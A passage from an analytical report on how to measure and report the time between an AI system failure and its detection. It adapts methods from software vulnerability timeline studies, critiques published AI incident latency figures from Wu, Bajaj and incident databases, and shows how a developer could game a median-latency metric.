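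Each of their measures has exactly one start and one end. If the record for a flaw does not give the date the maker received a report, they leave the time from report to fix blank. They do not substitute the date of public disclosure, because times measured from different starting points would not be comparable.

They treat every accurate date as an upper bound on when the event happened. A catalogue can list a flaw as exploited only after someone has seen an attack, so the attack came no later than the listing. When they have several dates for the same event, they keep the earliest. But subtracting one upper bound from another gives no bound on the interval. A late recorded start makes the interval look too short, and a late recorded end makes it look too long. The same is true of the interval between the earliest instance of an AI failure in the developer's logs and the earliest complaint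 a researcher can find online.

Many records give only the day. If an attack and a fix have the same date, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy leave the order unknown and treat the interval as anything from minus one to plus one day. Heng, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied 312 flaws in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*. When the timing was unclear, they instead assumed that the fix came before the announcement unless the announcement said otherwise. They report that a fix came first for 86% of flaws, but this assumption may account for part of that figure. They also found that the same fix could appear on different websites on different days. Building their timelines took about 1,000 hours, or roughly three hours per flaw, and timelines for AI failures would probably take at least as long.

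Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also keep positive and negative intervals apart. They had both an attack date and a fix date for 590 flaws. They set aside 135 because the attack date fell on a day when a catalogue added a large batch, and another 89 because they could not establish the order. Of the remaining 366, the recorded fix came first for 307, by a median of 188 days, and the recorded attack came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days. A single median over all 366 would make fixes look timely and hide the 59 cases that matter most to a defender. Averaging AI failures found before launch with failures found by users would hide the user-found failures in the same way.

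None of the 3,758 flaws had a dated report to its maker or a dated acknowledgement. All but two had a date for the first exploitation, but 2,401 of those dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 of the exploitation dates fell on days when someone was adding or importing a backlog. The catalogue of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed 287 flaws on its opening day in November 2021, so treating listing dates as exploitation dates would make it appear that attackers first exploited all 287 on the same day.

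The type of evidence greatly changed the results. In an earlier run, 40% of the exploitation dates were dates when someone had published attack code, rather than when an attack occurred. After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected this, the median time from attack to fix, for flaws that were attacked before they were fixed, fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. They found the mistake because they had recorded the source of every date.

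Stored records can sometimes supply better start dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite work by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. An AI developer could search past conversations in the same way if it had kept them.

### Published detection times for AI

Public databases of AI incidents have start dates for many cases, but the dates do not always record the same event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors. It dated 1,036 incidents from when the harm began, but for the other 865 it had to use the date under which a database listed the incident. The paper's results hold with either date, but anyone who calculated latencies from the combined column would be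 mixing two starting points, neither of which is the introduction or the first occurrence.

Acknowledgements are also hard to find in this source. Allmendinger and colleagues report that, in their securities filings, companies disclosed fewer than 2% of the incidents.

#### One agent system, 22 silent failures

The most detailed published latencies come from a single AI personal assistant. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) covers Wu's own system of AI agents, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends Wu the results. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic check reported no problem. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

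In one incident, a fault filled a store of research notes with error messages. A language model treated the messages as news and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but they caught almost none of the silent failures, while a person reading the output noticed about 70%. Wu points out that the tests' result is partly a matter of definition, because a failure that a test catches never becomes a silent incident.

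Wu defines the two events more clearly than most. The clock starts when the system begins to fail and stops when a person receives information they can act on. These events correspond roughly to first occurrence and recognition. The system's only user is also its developer, so complaints reach the developer without delay, and we cannot learn much from the figures about companies with millions of customers.

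The 60-day figure depends on what counts as detection. It comes from a backup that failed because the operating system denied it access to an external drive. Wu calls these 60 days the longest silence in the study, but elsewhere describes them as a 60-day investigation and reports that six theories about the cause failed over several weeks. Anyone testing theories about a failure already knows it exists, so if noticing the failure counts as detection, the latency was shorter than 60 days, perhaps by weeks. The 60-day figure can still fit Wu's definition, because the operators had nothing useful to act on until they found the cause.

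The range is also truncated. Wu included only incidents with a finished investigation, so any failure still silent at the end of the study is missing. (Wu calls the data right-censored, but right-truncated would be more accurate.) The system had been running only since early March and the study ended in June, so no failure could have been silent for much more than three months, and the slowest failures may not have had time to appear.

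In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) built an automatic reader to catch the kind of failure that produced the imaginary crisis. It checks new output for known patterns within 24 hours, but that is its schedule, not a measured latency, because it detected nothing in 12 days of full operation. In an earlier test, it had also missed all four failures of unfamiliar types. Of 24 past incidents Wu examined, 16 had left no trace in the text users see, so no reader of that text could have found them.

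#### A median of 72 hours

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a median time to detection of 72 hours across 36 public incidents, but it does not define when that time starts or ends.

Individual entries do not clear this up. Bajaj gives 48 hours for *Mata v. Avianca*, but Avianca's lawyers flagged the invented court decisions 14 days after the filing, and no reasonable choice of dates gives a shorter interval. Another entry gives 168 hours for a change in GPT-4's behaviour that OpenAI had not announced, although outsiders could hardly know the hour it began. Nearly all the published latencies of an hour or more are whole numbers of days, which suggests that they were estimated rather than calculated from dated records.

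The three-day median also conflicts with the paper's own categories. Bajaj defines a silent failure as one that people discover weeks to months later, and classifies 19 of the 36 incidents as silent, so by that definition the median should be at least weeks.

Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer checked 20 of them and agreed every time about the type of failure, but this agreement did not cover the detection time. One reference also pairs the identifier of Wu's first study with a different title, four different authors and the wrong year. The collection may still be useful as a list of cases to investigate, but the 72-hour figure should not count as evidence for or against gradual release.

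None of these sources compares systems released gradually with systems released all at once. Even with perfect dates for Wu's 22 incidents, we would not know whether a different kind of release would have revealed them earlier.

### Shorter latencies without earlier detection

If developers were judged by median latency, some would be tempted to lower the median without improving detection. Suppose Birch promises to reduce its median time from introduction to recognition, which is now 50 days. It could hire more people to read complaints, but it also has cheaper options.

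| What Birch does | Latencies it reports (days) | New median |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a file on every complaint as it arrives and calls this recognition | 3, 12, 208 | 12 days |
| Adds four spelling mistakes that staff noticed a day after release | 1, 1, 1, 1, 20, 50, 260 | 1 day |
| Stops reviewing old conversations, where it found its slowest failure | 20, 50 | 35 days |

None of these options makes any correction happen sooner. The last would do the most damage because the slowest failure would remain in the product. It is also the hardest to spot from outside, since the failure never enters the data. OpenAI found its agents' access to Medicare files by reviewing past incidents. The review added a latency of at least 44 days to its record, so a company that cared only about its median latency would have been better off skipping it.

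Latency to acknowledgement is just as easy to shorten. Birch could post a notice every Monday that some answers may be worse than usual, and so acknowledge every failure within a week of its introduction. Requiring acknowledgements to be specific enough for readers to check would prevent this.

Fixing the rules in advance removes some of these options. Before the year begins, Birch could publish the start and end events it will use, how it will separate one failure mode from another, how serious a failure must be to count, and how long it will follow each release. If the median looked bad in December, it could then no longer start counting spelling mistakes as failures. It would also have to say what evidence counts as recognition, such as the first time an engineer reproduces the failure on purpose.

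Wu's follow-up shows that such a commitment can hold when the result is disappointing. Before the automatic reader went into full operation, Wu fixed the rules of analysis, including a promise to publish negative results. The reader then raised no alarms in 12 days. Wu could easily have presented this as a success, but reported that the reader's accuracy was undefined. The commitment was still fairly weak, because Wu built the system, wrote the rules and judged the outcome.

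Publishing every date also lets readers calculate whichever latency they want. If Birch counted each failure as recognized when the complaint arrived, the published dates would show recognition and complaint on the same day every time, with repairs coming as late as before. A developer that published only its median latency could hide this.

The reporting form proposed in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) would be a good start. It has fields for the dates when an incident first occurred, when it was first detected and when the system returned to normal. Reporters can mark information as known, estimated or unknown, which is sensible because *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable. But the form does not specify whose detection counts. One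 developer could enter the date of the first complaint and another the date its engineers were convinced, and their figures would not be comparable. Separate fields for complaint, recognition and acknowledgement would solve this. The form also lacks a field for the date of introduction, which would help.

Neither advance rules nor complete dates can reveal failures that a developer has chosen not to look for. Planted faults could help here too. An outside auditor could add ten harmless faults a year without telling the staff who search for failures, then publish how many the staff found. A developer that stopped looking would find fewer of them, even though its median latency might improve in the same year.
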